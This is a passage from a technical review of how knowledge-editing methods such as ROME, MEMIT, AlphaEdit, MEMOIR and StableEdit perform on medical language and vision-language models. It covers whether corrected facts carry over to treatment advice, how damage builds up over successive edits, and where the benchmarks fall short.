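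An editor that put the correction in the prompt mostly preserved the format, but the model's output could still contradict the correction. In one example, the edit claimed that a photograph of a Mexican university library showed an Oxford college. The model identified the library, noted the conflict and rejected the edit. Rejecting a false claim was sensible, so these tests are weak evidence of how a model would treat a true correction. But they make MedFE's scores harder to trust if those scores also rely on teacher forcing.

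Unedited facts can also lead a model back to the old belief. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama3-8B. The edit had a perfect efficacy score, but the model still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 chains of related questions that had led to Hogwarts before the edit, 80 still did at least some of the time.

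Their measure, Indirect Fact Recovery, multiplies the probabilities of the original answers along a chain after the edit and divides this product by the same product before the edit. If a chain has two links whose probabilities fall from 1 to 0.8 and from 1 to 0.5, its score is 0.4. The scores are averaged across chains, with more weight on short ones, and a lower score means that less of the old fact can be recovered.

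| Editor on Llama3-8B | Efficacy | Indirect Fact Recovery | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.13 | 0.69 |

ROME hid the old fact best, but it also did the most damage to the surrounding facts, and a model can't follow a chain of damaged facts back to the old one. The benchmark seems to rest on only 24 edited facts. It also tests each link in the chain separately, so it shows that the old fact is recoverable but not how often a model would retrace the chain unprompted.

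The sacituzumab revision is similar. Suppose an edit changes the model's answer to say that the European guideline no longer recommends the drug. The model may still encode the facts that the FDA approved it for urothelial cancer and that 27% of patients responded. It could then derive the old recommendation from those two facts when asked to reason about a patient whose earlier treatments have failed. Both facts would need separate edits, or a target text that explained why they no longer justify recommending the drug.

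*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences of an edit more directly. Software extracted rules from a graph of general facts, and a language model used them to write questions. One rule holds that spouses share a nationality, so an edit to an actress's citizenship should also change the answer about her husband's. When GPT-2 Large was edited with constrained fine-tuning, word overlap with the right answer was 24.6% for the edited facts and 0.5% for their supposed consequences, the largest gap in the study.

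That result is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and scored poorly even on the edited facts. The rules are often only tendencies, such as those about spouses, and some of the sample questions don't depend on an edit, such as one about Carl Sagan's occupation. Another editor, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.3% on the edited facts and 14.3% on their consequences. Consequences can't follow from an edit that failed, so the questions about consequences must partly measure something else.

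Supplying the correction in the prompt doesn't remove the difficulty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined systems that break a question into steps and insert the new fact at the appropriate step, and found that the insertion disrupted the later steps. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) instead trains the model to write out its reasoning from the edited fact and base its answer on that reasoning. This resembles SGR-Edit, but the model learns a general skill of reasoning from corrections, whereas SGR-Edit inserts one finished rationale at a time.

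No one appears to have run tests like these on medical corrections. ThinkEval mentions outdated healthcare advice only as a motivation. MedEditBench's new scenarios apply one corrected fact to one patient, and Chen and colleagues leave both multi-step inference and models specialised in reasoning to future work.

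## Do corrected facts change the treatment advice a model gives?

In the most detailed test published so far, corrections brought no measurable improvement in treatment advice. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) gave small language models the results of recent cancer trials, then tested each result in five ways, from a direct question to an open request for a recommendation. The best methods raised accuracy on the direct question from 35% to about 95%, but scores for recommendations did not change. This may be partly due to the test itself, because a recommendation can be sound without depending on the trial result.

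### From trial results to updates

The trial results come from HemOnc.org, a database whose curators record how cancer treatments compared in published studies. Each MedKIT update has six parts: two treatments, the relation between them, the disease, the clinical setting and the endpoint (the outcome the trial measured). The relation is "superior", "inferior" or "no difference". When a trial reported several endpoints, the researchers kept one, giving priority to overall survival and progression-free survival. They converted the entries using fixed rules and no language model, producing 6,196 updates from 4,098 studies published between 1960 and 2026.

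The main experiments used the 283 updates from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The researchers grouped them by week into 48 batches of about six updates each and applied the batches in order, as a developer maintaining a model might. They tested three models with 4 billion parameters (Gemma-3, its medical version MedGemma, and Qwen-3) and two with 8 billion (Llama-3.1 and Bio-Medical-Llama-3).

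Before any update, the models answered 35% of the direct questions correctly, about what they would get by guessing among three options. MedKIT therefore mostly tests whether a method can add a missing fact, and is weaker evidence about whether it can replace an outdated one. The researchers also left out comparisons on which studies disagreed (154 in the full set), and in some of those a later trial probably overturned an earlier one.

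### Five questions about one update

The paper's own illustration is an update about chemotherapy for colon cancer in the adjuvant setting, meaning after surgery, to stop the cancer from returning. FULV combines the drugs fluorouracil and leucovorin, and IFL adds a third drug, irinotecan. According to the update, FULV is inferior to IFL for disease-free survival. Fitted to MedKIT's templates, the five probes look like this:

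| Probe | What the model is asked | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Choose the option that describes disease-free survival with FULV compared to IFL | "Inferior" |
| Paraphrase | Select the option that reflects disease-free survival with FULV versus IFL | "Inferior" |
| Reversed order | Choose the option that describes disease-free survival with IFL compared to FULV | "Superior" |
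| Open comparison | Given the disease, setting, endpoint and both treatments, summarise how well each works | Any text that favours IFL |
| Treatment recommendation | Given only the disease and setting, describe a treatment, with drugs, timing, dose and route | Advice consistent with favouring IFL |

The direct question measures efficacy and the paraphrase measures paraphrase generality, though the rewording is very slight. The other three measure transfer. A program scores the first three by matching the label. GPT-4o scores the last two from 1 to 5, and the researchers convert those scores to a 0-to-1 scale.

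The example is clinically wrong. *Irinotecan fluorouracil plus leucovorin is not superior to fluorouracil plus leucovorin alone* (2007) reports that disease-free and overall survival did not differ between the two regimens in a trial of 1,264 patients with stage III colon cancer. IFL, the regimen with irinotecan, was also more toxic. Within 60 days of entering the trial, 14 patients on IFL had died, compared with five on FULV, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Irinotecan Not Effective in Adjuvant Therapy for Colon Cancer* (2007). A later Greek trial, *A randomized phase III trial of adjuvant chemotherapy with irinotecan*, also found no significant benefit.

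Irinotecan does help patients whose colon cancer has spread to other organs, so the example may apply a real result to the wrong stage of the disease. The mistake could be in the database entry or only in the illustration. Either way, a model that fully learned this update would start recommending the more dangerous regimen, and MedKIT would score that as a success.

### What happened to the scores

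The table shows the change in score after each update, in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Direct question | Paraphrase | Reversed order | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Continual post-training | +59 | +47 | +24 | −2 | −1 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
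| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |

For continual post-training, the paper's main text gives lower gains than the table does, at +49, +36 and +19 on the first three probes. The table averages the paper's full results for three LoRA-based methods (LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR). The main text's figures may also include DPO and GRPO, which did worse. These two methods learn from preferences or rewards instead of target answers. Both sets of figures show the same pattern.

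MEMOIR had the largest gain on the direct question and kept most of it when the wording changed. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, designed it to store edits in a second weight matrix, Wₘ, which starts as all zeros and sits beside one layer's original matrix, W₀. The layer's output becomes

W₀a + Wₘ(M ⊙ a)

where a is the layer's input vector, M is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The mask lets only a small number of entries through, so each edit changes only the matching columns of Wₘ and mostly leaves earlier edits alone. To build the mask, the method averages the input vectors over the prompt's tokens and marks the largest entries. It then moves the marks to other positions by a fixed shuffle, which keeps edits away from the columns that matter most to every prompt. Similar prompts have similar large entries, so they get similar masks.

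MEMOIR compares each new question's mask with the stored masks. If the overlap with the closest one reaches a threshold, the memory switches on with that stored mask. Otherwise the memory stays off and the model runs as if unedited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mask marks 100 positions and the threshold is 60. A paraphrase that shares 85 positions with the original question would activate the memory. A request for a treatment recommendation names neither FULV nor IFL, so it might share only 30, and the stored result could not then influence the advice. That would explain why MEMOIR's recommendation score barely moved, although the memory could also have been active without helping.

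GRACE and IKE lost almost all their gains on the paraphrase, which changes only a few words. The paraphrases apparently fell outside GRACE's radius. IKE had to retrieve the right edit and add it to the prompt. It must have failed to retrieve it, because the models' paraphrase scores rose by 53 points when the researchers put the true statement in the prompt themselves. WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory and learns when to route a question through it, handled rewording slightly better, but it had gained only 14 points before the rewording.

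Continual post-training transferred best overall, with a gain of 24 points on the reversed question. On open comparisons its average change was −2 points, but this combines a loss of 9 to 22 points for Bio-Medical-Llama-3 with an average gain of about 2 for the other four models. MedGemma behaved much like Gemma-3, so its medical training didn't help.

The two weight editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, damaged the models. Open comparisons had scored 0.67 before the updates, so a loss of 59 points left them close to the lowest possible score, and the damage grew as updates accumulated. AlphaEdit had held up through 3,000 successive general-knowledge edits in the replication by Suresh and Hariharan, but here 283 edits damaged the models. These editors were built for facts with one subject and one short object, so they are poorly suited to a comparison between two regimens for one endpoint in one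 setting. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately for each base architecture, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. MEMIT's results also varied widely, from a gain of 45 points on the direct question with Qwen-3 to a loss of 8 with Llama-3.1.

### Checking the judge against clinicians

The scores on the two open probes depend on GPT-4o's judgment, so Thede and colleagues asked two clinicians to score the same 100 answers independently. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the answers in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

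| Agreement | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two clinicians | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Between GPT-4o and the clinicians' average | 0.83 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o's scores matched the clinicians' about as closely as the two clinicians' scores matched each other. When the clinicians agreed on an answer, GPT-4o's score differed from theirs on the five-point scale by an average of 0.31 points for comparisons and 0.43 for recommendations. When they disagreed, the average difference rose to 1.82 for comparisons and 1.32 for recommendations.

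The raters agreed less on a more basic question, which of the two treatments each recommendation favoured, if either. GPT-4o matched the clinicians 51% of the time, and the clinicians matched each other only 62% of the time. With this much disagreement, a score for whether the advice favours the right treatment can't be very precise.

The researchers also compared seven judge models. On open comparisons, all seven sorted the methods into the same three groups: models given the correct evidence at the top, AlphaEdit at the bottom, and everything else in between. On recommendations, five judges separated the models given the evidence from the rest in the same way, while GPT-4o and one other differed slightly. The judges can thus detect a large improvement, but they can't distinguish a change of one or two points, such as MEMOIR's, from no change.

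### Giving the models the answer

An editing method might fail on the open probes because the probes are too hard for small models. To test this, the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt instead of editing the model. One version of the prompt included the true statement of the comparison, and the other included the trial's abstract. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

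| Evidence in the prompt | Direct question | Paraphrase | Reversed order | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| Trial abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

The same models could therefore score much higher on both open probes when given the relevant fact. Llama-3.1's recommendation score, for example, rose by 49 points with the true statement and 47 with the abstract. These results are hard to reconcile with an appendix to the paper, which concludes that even correct evidence doesn't produce strong gains on open tasks.

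With the true statement in the prompt, accuracy rose to about 95% on the direct question but, unexpectedly, only about 56% on the reversed one. The models seem to have copied the label without flipping it. With the abstract, which reports the result in different words, they did about equally well on both questions.

A model can also answer some reversed questions correctly by repeating its stored answer, because about 43% of MedKIT's comparisons have the answer "no difference", which stays the same when the treatments swap places. If the 283 tested updates have a similar balance, a model that always did this would score about 43%. MEMOIR scored about 54%, so repetition could account for much of its apparent transfer, especially if recent trials found no difference more often than older ones. Continual post-training's score of about 64%, roughly the same as with the abstract in the prompt,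 is better evidence that the models learned the relation.

The evidence in the prompt also gave the models a hint that no edit supplies. A request for a recommendation names only the disease and setting, whereas the evidence names the two treatments the judge looks for. Some of the 34- and 40-point gains could come from the model just discussing those treatments. A control prompt that named both treatments but left out the result would test this. Prompts for open comparisons always name both treatments, so the failure there is more convincing. A model that correctly chooses "inferior" from a list 95% of the time should be able to state the same result in a sentence.

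### When good advice doesn't depend on the trial

The recommendation scores averaged 0.47 before any update. The judge gives 3 out of 5, which converts to 0.5, to advice that is neutral or gives no evidence of a preference. Many of the recommendations probably mentioned neither treatment, before or after the update.

According to the National Cancer Institute's *Colon Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)*, the standard adjuvant treatment for stage III colon cancer is now FOLFOX, which adds oxaliplatin to fluorouracil and leucovorin, and a similar regimen called CAPOX is also acceptable. A model that recommended FOLFOX would be giving sound advice, but it would probably get a neutral score no matter how well it had learned the comparison between FULV and IFL. Its score could rise only if it mentioned an older regimen that the patient shouldn't receive.

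Nearly half of the updates in the full set may be unable to change the advice because their comparisons are labeled "no difference". Learning that two treatments work equally well is no reason to switch from one to the other, and the judge treats them as interchangeable.

The choice between two treatments labelled "no difference" may still matter for the patient, because the label covers only one endpoint. That is the correct label for FULV and IFL, yet one of them caused more deaths from toxicity. Similarly, after TROPiCS-04, MedKIT's rules would presumably label sacituzumab govitecan and chemotherapy as no different, and the judge would accept a recommendation for either. A model could therefore get full marks for recommending sacituzumab govitecan, even though the European urologists had dropped it.

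Thede and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether advice is consistent with a comparison, not whether it is clinically correct. The judge doesn't check doses, contraindications or safety, even though the prompt asks for a dose. The labels also omit the size of a benefit, the uncertainty around it and differences between patient groups. MedKIT shows that current methods rarely carry a new fact into free text, but it can't show how many recommendations should have changed but didn't.

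### The same pattern outside cancer

MedKIT covers only oncology, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment on WikiBigEdit, a collection of changing facts from the public database Wikidata. They tested four methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B. A program checked whether each response contained the right answer, so these results don't depend on a judge model. The changes are again in percentage points:

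| Method | Direct question | Paraphrase | Multi-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | +75.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMOIR | +52.2 | +38.1 | −0.8 |
| SEEKR | +41.9 | +20.2 | −1.9 |
| MEMIT | +38.1 | +22.8 | 0.0 |

The gap is therefore not limited to cancer trials or GPT-4o's scoring. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes the same failure in general-knowledge editing, where a model can name a new prime minister but not the party they lead. However, WikiBigEdit has no equivalent of the treatment-recommendation probe, so it can't be used to determine how much of MedKIT's final result comes from the way that probe works.

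MEMIT left the multi-step score unchanged on the same two models where it had lowered MedKIT's open-comparison scores by 66 and 73 points. If the multi-step score had room to fall, this supports the idea that MEMIT is particularly unsuited to clinical comparisons.

### What a test on a frontier model would need

The models edited in MedKIT are far smaller than the ones most people consult. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a larger gap between edit success and reasoning accuracy in smaller models, which gives some reason to expect better transfer in larger ones. But frontier models also reason at length before answering, which could make editing harder. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the editing methods that spread a correction to new questions also broke the model's reasoning format, while GRACE and IKE failed to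 generalise. The largest model in the MedKIT experiments, Claude Opus 4.1, was given evidence in its prompt but was not edited.

The first obstacle to a comparable test is that developers keep the weights of most frontier models private. A developer would have to make the edits itself or let outside evaluators make them. The test should also include facts that the model confidently gets wrong, which evaluators could find by asking each question several times before the edit. Without such facts, MedKIT's recent trials would still mainly test whether a method can fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

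The patient cases would take the most work, because clinicians would have to write ones in which the new fact changes the correct advice. Both treatments would have to suit the patient, no third option could be better, and the difference between the two would have to be large enough to decide the choice. One sacituzumab case could describe a patient with urothelial cancer that has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy and doesn't overexpress HER2. The unedited model would have to recommend sacituzumab, and the edited model would have to stop recommending it. A matching case in which the drug is still appropriate, such as an approved use in breast cancer, would show whether the edit had also changed advice that should stay the same.

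Frontier models can often search the web and could find the new trial result even if the edit had failed, so evaluators should run each case with search on and off. They should sample several answers per case, because advice can vary between attempts. They should also include the sham edit that MedEditBench lacked, and edits whose target is a rationale, as in SGR-Edit, which MedKIT did not test. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote which answer should then judge whether the advice, including the dose, is safe and correct for that patient.

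## What else changes in a model when its medical facts are edited?

An edit that corrects one answer can also change neighbouring medical facts, such as the uses of a similar drug. It can undo an earlier correction or weaken general abilities such as arithmetic and writing readable sentences. One edit usually does little harm, but the harm adds up over the hundreds of edits a maintained medical model would need.

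### How interference builds up

T edits change a weight matrix from W₀ to W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T, where each Δ is one edit's update. If the first edit made the matrix return the value v₁ for the key k₁, the later updates add Δ₂k₁ + Δ₃k₁ + … + Δ_Tk₁ to that value. As in the two-dimensional ROME example, each of these terms is larger when the later edit's key is more similar to k₁.

The total also depends on whether the updates point the same way. If 100 updates each have size 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has size 10, the square root of 100. If they all point in the same direction, it has size 100. Even a cosine similarity of 0.1 between every pair gives a sum of size about 33. Medical edits probably overlap more than random facts do, because drugs and cancers appear in similar sentences.

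Editing several layers adds another problem. In MedEditBench, the editing methods that locate and rewrite facts changed layers 4 to 8. A new edit to layers 4 to 7 alters the key that an old correction in layer 8 depends on, because layer 8 receives its input through them.

Whether edits are made together or one after another therefore matters as well as their number. MEMIT handled 10,000 general facts, and 100 medical ones, when it inserted each set in a single calculation. But when Chen and colleagues applied MEMIT edits one after another, both of their LLaMA models broke down within 50 edits. The models and tests differ, but a single calculation can balance all the edits against each other, while a series of separate calculations can't. A developer using MEMIT would probably do better to keep the original weights and recalculate all the corrections together whenever a new one is needed.

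### One hundred edits in a row

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on MedEditBench after 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 successive edits. LoRA was one of the best methods for single edits, but its accuracy fell most sharply and was near zero after 50 to 100. MEMIT's accuracy also fell quickly, while AlphaEdit kept moderate accuracy through 100 edits. Edits lasted better when the target was a rationale than when it was an answer or a reference text.

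A score near zero on multiple-choice questions is much worse than guessing, so a model that gets one has probably stopped giving usable answers. The researchers inspected the LLaMA models edited with MEMIT and found that they produced nonsense, such as random punctuation. This breakdown is called model collapse.

They also ran four general tests. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, TriviaQA tests factual recall, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. These are the scores (%):

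| Model | Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit, 100 edits | MEMIT, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | HellaSwag | 79.2 | 78.5 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| LLaMA-8B | TriviaQA | 51.9 | 48.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-8B | TruthfulQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| LLaMA-8B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-7B | HellaSwag | 80.4 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-7B | TriviaQA | 32.4 | 35.3 | 27.7 | 21.8 |
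| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 64.7 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 81.9 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 1.1 |

ROME broke LLaMA-3B in the same way as MEMIT did, whatever the target text. Qwen-7B lasted longer under MEMIT. It still solved 65.9% of the mathematics problems after 50 edits, but only 1.1% after 100, so a model that passes a check halfway through a series of edits may fail by the end.

Whether the damage shows up also depends on the test. LLaMA-8B scored 47.9% on TruthfulQA after it had collapsed, and the collapsed LLaMA-3B scored 51.5% after 50 edits, slightly more than before any editing. Collapsed models can probably still score this well because the test compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, so the model never has to write anything.

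AlphaEdit considerably damaged the models' medical knowledge, although it looks safe in the table. Chen and colleagues tested edited models on eight medical subjects in MMLU, including anatomy, nutrition and clinical knowledge. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, accuracy had fallen by 9.5% on LLaMA-8B, 9.3% on LLaMA-3B and 28.3% on Qwen-7B. On non-medical subjects, the two LLaMA models lost only 3.3% and 3.1%.

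These figures are almost certainly percentage points rather than relative changes, though the paper doesn't specify. Qwen-7B's score in MMLU's "Other" category, where about half the questions are on health, fell by 16.5 points. A medical loss of 28.3 points would explain most of that drop. A relative loss of 28.3% would be only about 21 points, so the category's business and miscellaneous questions would need to have lost about 12 points. No other non-medical category lost more than 3.1 points.

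MEMIT also lowered medical scores more than non-medical ones at first. After 20 edits with plain answers as targets, LLaMA-3B's medical score had dropped from 63.7% to 33.0%, and its non-medical score from 60.5% to 50.6%. After 50 edits, both were about 26%, close to what guessing would give.

Using rationales as edit targets to improve a model's explanations might damage more of its other knowledge than using plain answers, a drawback that the MedEditBench paper plays down. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, LLaMA-3B had lost 6.2 points on TriviaQA with rationales as targets, compared with 2.6 with plain answers. Chen and colleagues are right that the choice of editor matters far more, since models edited with MEMIT or ROME scored zero on that test whichever type of target was used.

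### Forty-eight batches of cancer updates

Thede and colleagues measured all three kinds of damage while applying MedKIT's 283 cancer updates in weekly batches. To test neighbouring facts, they paired each update with a comparison about a different disease in the same group of cancers. To test earlier edits, they set aside two updates from each batch and retested the growing pool after every second batch. They measured general ability with CapTrack, a set of tests that compares an edited model with the original. Its competence score covers abilities such as factual knowledge and reasoning.

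The table shows averages over the five models. The first three numeric columns show changes from the unedited model in percentage points, and the last shows the relative loss of competence.

| Method | Neighbouring facts | New updates | Earlier updates, retested | Competence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | −38 | −14 | −19 | 79% |
| MEMIT | −27 | +11 | −3 | 36% |
| WISE | 0 | +8 | 0 | 10% |
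| MEMOIR | +2 | +47 | +17 | 5% |
| GRACE | 0 | +11 | +13 | 4% |
| IKE | +1 | +19 | +2 | 0% |
| LoRA-Merge | −6 | +39 | +16 | 5% |
| O-LoRA | −6 | +49 | +21 | 5% |
| SEEKR | −4 | +51 | +30 | 4% |

(The gains on new updates differ from those on the direct question alone because this score also covers paraphrases and reversed comparisons.)

MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which change the model's existing weights directly, did by far the most damage to neighbouring facts and general ability. But the results varied widely between models. MEMIT lowered Llama-3.1's score on neighbouring facts by 56 points, but Qwen-3's by only 4.

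MEMOIR learned new updates well but then lost most of them. The loss is 32 points in the paper's main text but averages about 30 in the full results. Similar prompts share many of the columns in which MEMOIR stores its edits, so a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. MedKIT's questions all follow the same templates, which may make the overwriting worse than it would be with questions from clinicians.

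IKE's score on earlier updates fell by 17 points even though it changes no weights, so a model can stop applying an old correction that nothing has overwritten. This presumably happens because the right stored correction gets harder to find as the collection grows.

The three LoRA-based methods of continual post-training caused milder drift. On four of the five models, they left neighbouring facts almost unchanged, with an average loss of 0.2 points, but Bio-Medical-Llama-3 lost between 21 and 31 points. That model also got worse at open comparisons about the updated treatments themselves, so it may have lost some of its general ability to write comparisons. SEEKR retained the most because it trains again on examples from earlier batches, but this protects only the facts in those examples.

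Small losses of competence may be partly noise. CapTrack's summary counts every decline and treats every improvement as zero, so random variation alone would produce a loss. This especially affects GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE, because the researchers tested them on a smaller sample.

Those three methods also made the models much slower, because they need their own code to produce an answer and standard high-speed software doesn't support that code. Each benchmark case took roughly 100 to 500 seconds, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for most other methods.

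### Is AlphaEdit stable or not?

AlphaEdit was the most stable editor in MedEditBench and the most destructive in MedKIT. Some of the difference could come from the number of edits, because the damage accelerated as edits accumulated in MedEditBench too. In MMLU's "Other" category, LLaMA-8B lost 1.3 points over the first 50 edits and another 5.1 over the next 50. But AlphaEdit has remained stable over far longer sequences of general-knowledge edits, so the number of edits can't explain all of the difference.

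The similarity of the updates may matter more. MedKIT's questions share most of their wording, yet two almost identical questions can have opposite answers. Suppose two keys have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.99. They are only 0.14 apart, so a matrix that gives them values one unit apart must magnify the difference about seven times. It would also magnify that direction in every other input. AlphaEdit would be vulnerable to this because it tries to preserve earlier edits while adding new ones. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the tuning results, in which Thede and colleagues found no setting for AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1 that met their minimum standard for neighbouring facts.

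### Editors built for long sequences

Some newer editors are designed to prevent this build-up, and Ma and colleagues explain why they can still work after thousands of edits. For each edit, these editors compute a value gradient, which shows how a layer's output would have to change to produce the target answer. Part of that gradient is common to all the edits, and part is specific to one fact. Repeatedly adding the common part pushes the weights in the same direction every time, as in the example above, where 100 updates summed to 100 instead of 10.

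Their own editor, StableEdit, keeps a running estimate of the gradients' mean, m, and covariance, Σ. It then normalises each new gradient v:

ṽ = Σ^(−1/2)(v − m)

Subtracting m removes the common part, and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) evens out directions in which the gradients vary a lot or very little. The editor then finds the update Δ that minimises

‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

where the columns of H are the layer's inputs for the current batch, the columns of V are the desired changes in output, based on the normalised gradients, and λ sets the penalty for a large update. According to the paper's analysis, updates for unrelated facts end up nearly at right angles to each other and stay limited in size. The estimates also improve as edits accumulate, so later edits can work better when earlier ones have come before them.

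The researchers made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in steps of 100. StableEdit's efficacy was 90.6% on zsRE and 88.9% on UltraEditBench, another set of general facts. AlphaEdit's was 86.1% and 4.5%, another sign that its stability depends on the data, and MEMIT's was below 1% on both. The model edited with StableEdit also performed close to the original on five language tasks through 30,000 edits.

These results are strong evidence that long sequences of edits don't have to destroy a model, but two of the supporting measurements are weaker than they look. Ma and colleagues report a "dramatic collapse" when they remove the normalisation. On Mistral-7B, efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.13%, but the unedited model had scored 39.14%, and the other scores also returned to their original levels. Without normalisation, the editor apparently left the model almost unchanged rather than breaking it.

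The locality scores have a similar problem. They measure accuracy, so they can't show that the model's other answers stayed the same. On UltraEditBench, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on supposedly unrelated questions rose from 27.2% to 69.1% after StableEdit's edits. An editor that left those answers unchanged would have kept the score near 27%. The edits may have taught the model the expected style of answer.

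The medical evidence is even narrower. StableEdit beats UltraEdit on MedCF in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but the test covers only the edited question, a rewording of it and unrelated facts. It includes no patient cases or treatment recommendations, so the result doesn't show that the edits carry over to clinical questions. MedCF also has only about 4,000 entries, too few to test 20,000 medical edits.

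Before making the real corrections, StableEdit makes a small number of practice edits to estimate the mean and covariance reliably. In one experiment, the researchers used MedCF for this warm-up stage, and scores on two general test sets barely changed. But MedCF's targets are deliberately false, so the warm-up would write false medical facts into the model unless a developer collected only the statistics and discarded the updates.

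### How a benchmark can miss a wrong contraindication

Propranolol can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, so doctors avoid prescribing it to them. A ROME edit that taught a model about the drug's use for essential tremor would also be active when the model was asked about propranolol and asthma. If the edited model stopped warning about asthma, the developer would notice only if they had tested that specific fact.

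If editing introduces an error, a general benchmark probably doesn't include the question that would reveal it. Even if it did, MMLU has about 1,600 questions in its eight medical subjects, so one new error would lower the medical score by only 0.06 percentage points. Gains on other questions can also cancel out the losses, even if some of the lost answers were warnings. The score also gives every question equal weight, whether it concerns a vitamin or a fatal drug reaction.

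Tests of other abilities show even less of the damage to a model's medical performance. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen-7B had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and 2.9 in factual recall, while its medical score had dropped by 28.3. A developer who ran only the mathematics and recall tests would have concluded that the edits had improved the model.

MedKIT's test of neighbouring facts would also miss the asthma error, because it covers a different disease and compares how well treatments work. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring of recommendations doesn't check contraindications. MedCF comes closer, since it tests other facts about the same subject, but it doesn't single out those where a mistake could injure someone.

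A more useful check would start with the edited drug's contraindications, interactions and dose limits, add those of closely related drugs, and test the model on each one before and after the edit. The developer would need to review every answer that changed from right to wrong, even if average accuracy had improved. Some questions should be patient cases that don't mention the danger directly, such as a request for tremor treatment from someone who uses an inhaler. A model might pick "asthma" from a list of contraindications but still recommend propranolol to that patient.

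## Can edits correct models that read medical images?

An edit can usually make a model that reads medical images give a chosen answer to one question about one image, but is much less likely to make it give that answer only when it is true. In the tests described below, edited models often repeated a corrected answer for images where it was wrong, or missed the same disease in a different kind of scan.

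A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small network called the projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model combines them with the question to write an answer. An error can therefore come from how the model encodes the image, the medical fact it uses, or how it connects the two.

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The usual sign is a thin white line at the edge of the lung with no blood vessels visible beyond it. A model looks at the X-ray and says there is no pneumothorax. Two further questions help to locate the error:

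| Source of the error | Asked whether the X-ray shows such a line | Told about the line in words, without the image, and asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | Wrong | Right |
| The fact it recalls | Right | Wrong |
| The link between them | Right | Right |

A developer should also ask about the line on normal X-rays, because a model that always says yes would otherwise pass. A wrong answer could also mean that the encoder's output contained information about the line but the language model couldn't use it. To check, the developer could train a small classifier to detect the line from the encoder's output alone.

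Editors such as ROME suit only the factual error. Editing the language model can't restore a detail that the encoder never captured, but it can make the model answer "pneumothorax" to this question. The model might then give the same diagnosis to a patient with healthy lungs. The edit therefore needs two more tests, one with a normal X-ray and one with another patient's pneumothorax.

### MedMKEB: false diagnoses as targets

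*MedMKEB* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for editing medical models that handle both images and text. It has 6,987 questions, more than half of them about diagnosis, and three medical experts reviewed the entire set. Every edit is counterfactual, meaning that its target answer is false. For example, the target for an X-ray showing a lung nodule is "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung).

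MEND had the best overall results. The table compares it with IKE, which puts the correction in the prompt. The transfer scores come from the appendix of the 2025 preprint and cover questions one step away from the edit, such as one about a possible complication of pleural effusion.

| Model | Efficacy, MEND | Image locality, MEND | Transfer, unedited | Transfer, MEND | Transfer, IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
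| Biomed-Qwen2-VL | 99.9% | 92.8% | 23.2% | 21.2% | 48.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 100.0% | 87.0% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 97.6% | 57.0% | 8.8% | 16.2% | Not listed |

MEND made almost every edit, but on two of the three models its transfer score was no better than without editing. IKE roughly doubled the score on those two models. On LLaVA-Med, IKE's efficacy was only 7.9%, which the researchers attribute to medical training weakening the model's ability to learn from its prompt.

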